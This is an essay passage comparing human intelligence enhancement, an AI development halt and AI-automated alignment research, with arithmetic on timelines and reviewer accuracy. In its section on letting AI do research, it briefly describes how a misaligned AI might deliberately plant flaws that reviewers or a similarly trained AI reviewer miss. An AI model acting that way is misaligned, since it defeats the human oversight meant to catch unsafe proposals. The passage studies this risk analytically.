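In this model, stopping AGI for one year helps as much as solving alignment one year sooner, because each removes one year in which AGI could arrive. But a halt could remove many more. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, people have a 1.5% chance of reaching year 40 without it. If a treaty cut the yearly chance to 1%, that figure would rise to 67%. Speeding up enhancement by ten years, from year 50 to year 40, would then add 6.4 percentage points to the chance of getting there without AGI, instead of one. Someone who wants enhancement to matter therefore has even more reason to want a halt.

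In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that making humans smarter than Einstein is not a plan for surviving an AI breakthrough in 2028 or 2032, and cannot run alongside AI development. Even if AI helped to enhance some researchers quickly, those researchers would have to design an aligned superintelligence while racing companies that could skip the difficult part. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want governments to shut down frontier AI development first. They add that people who dislike enhancement can still support the shutdown and argue about the rest later.

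AI executives have proposed a much smaller slowdown. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) describes a 12 September essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. He hoped to gain an extra year or two. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

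Two years could be very useful to researchers who already have a promising approach. But a child conceived on the first day of a two-year slowdown would be about 15 months old when it ended. By the timetables above, the halt would have to last between 30 and 55 years.

Some people want a pause that lasts until a condition is met, however long that takes. Zvi reports that Paul Christiano now wants AI companies to stop until alignment and security are in a much better state. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Either pause could in principle last long enough for enhanced children to grow up, though neither proposal depends on them.

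International agreements can last for decades. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, and most of its members have never built a bomb, though North Korea joined it, left and built several. But a halt on AI would get harder to enforce as computers became cheaper. If the price of computing halved every three years, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost about $2.4 million after 36 years, even without better methods. Inspectors would then have to find projects that a rich individual could pay for, instead of watching a few enormous data centres.

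A pause with no plan for ending it also only postpones the danger. Benson-Tilsen expects AI progress to continue slowly during any pause, because exploratory research is so hard to police. He wants people to use the time for something that could make them permanently safe. He is right that a long pause needs a purpose, but voters would have to accept the ban's drawbacks for decades before the first enhanced researcher published any work.

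### Letting AI do the research

AI companies hope that AI systems will solve alignment much sooner. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI aims by March 2028 to have an AI researcher that can make progress on both deep learning and alignment. If the system arrived twenty years late, in 2048, the oldest enhanced children in Benson-Tilsen's timetable would be about 16.

Anthropic's employees told METR that AI contributes to the company's research mainly by assisting people rather than by working independently, though METR saw signs that this would soon change. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised METR as finding that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to model training.

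AI systems do their best research when a program can score every attempt, and researchers have managed to turn at least one alignment problem into that form. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied how people might supervise a model more capable than themselves. They used a weak model in place of the people. It labelled a set of examples, getting some wrong, and the researchers trained a much stronger model on those labels. They then calculated

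(*student* − *weak*) / (*ceiling* − *weak*)

where *weak* is the weak model's accuracy, *student* is the accuracy of the strong model after this training, and *ceiling* is the accuracy it reaches when it learns from correct labels. If these are 60%, 81% and 90%, the student has recovered 70% of the gap. On language tasks, a version of GPT-4 supervised by a model at the level of GPT-2 performed about as well as GPT-3.5.

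An AI agent could try hundreds of training methods on this problem and keep whichever scored highest. But the experimenters could calculate the score only because they already had the right answers. Nobody will have them for questions that only a superintelligence can answer. And a method that works despite a supervisor's honest mistakes might fail with a model that has a reason to exploit those mistakes.

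The same difficulty explains why AI's success in mathematics may not carry over to alignment. Zvi reports that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, before Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Nobody could have read the longer version, but a person needs to confirm only that the short statement at the top really is the Riemann hypothesis, because the computer checks the rest. In alignment, people do not yet know how to write the statement to be proved, so a program has nothing to check a proof against.

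Yudkowsky and Soares think people could not tell whether an AI system's alignment proposal was safe. If most proposals were unsound, reviewers would have to be very accurate. Suppose one proposal in ten is sound, and reviewers accept every sound proposal along with 20% of the unsound ones. Out of 100 proposals, they accept 10 sound ones and 18 unsound ones, so nearly two thirds of the accepted proposals are unsound. For 95% of accepted proposals to be sound, reviewers would have to reject more than 99% of the unsound ones. Producing a thousand times as many proposals would not change these proportions.

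Reviewers could measure how good they are by planting errors in sound proposals and counting how many they catch. They could also have other AI systems look for flaws, since flaws are often easier to see once someone has pointed them out. These precautions are sensible and might be enough for a system only slightly more capable than its reviewers. But people can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, and a misaligned AI might deliberately produce a different kind, which an AI reviewer with the same training might let through.

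Automated alignment research is much more likely than enhancement to produce results before AGI arrives, because it can start now. If developers will not stop, they have little choice but to use AI for this research and check its work as well as they can. A long halt could allow time to wait for better reviewers. Modestly enhanced researchers might be more useful for checking AI proposals than for coming up with their own.

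### Could AI speed up the biology?

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI designed for biotechnology might also bring enhancement forward. It could speed up only the development of the method, not pregnancy or growing up. On Millidge's shorter estimate, the first enhanced children would turn 20 in 36 years: 15 to develop the method, one for pregnancy and 20 for growing up. If AI made development ten times as fast, the total would fall to 22.5 years, and even instant development would leave 21.

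Some of the development would also be hard to speed up. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, succeeded partly because it could learn from about 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out over half a century. Scientists have no similar dataset of IQ scores from people with hundreds of edited variants. AI could help design better editing tools and suggest which variants affect the brain, but laboratories would still have to wait for cells to grow into eggs, and doctors would have to monitor the first children for years to learn whether they were healthy.

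AI could make the biggest difference to methods that work on adults, because researchers wouldn't have to wait for children to grow up. If AI could predict how a drug or implant would change a person's thinking, researchers could skip most of the failed attempts that make Benson-Tilsen expect a long search. But that would require a very good understanding of how brains think, and Millidge points out that anyone who had it could also build AGI directly or emulate a brain. He concludes that enhancement comes before AGI in only a surprisingly narrow range of futures.

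A halt could widen that range if it allowed AI that was useful for biology and little else. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics chips over a few weeks, a tiny fraction of the computing power a frontier language model needs. A treaty could permit projects of that size and forbid the largest training runs, at least until better methods made small projects dangerous too.
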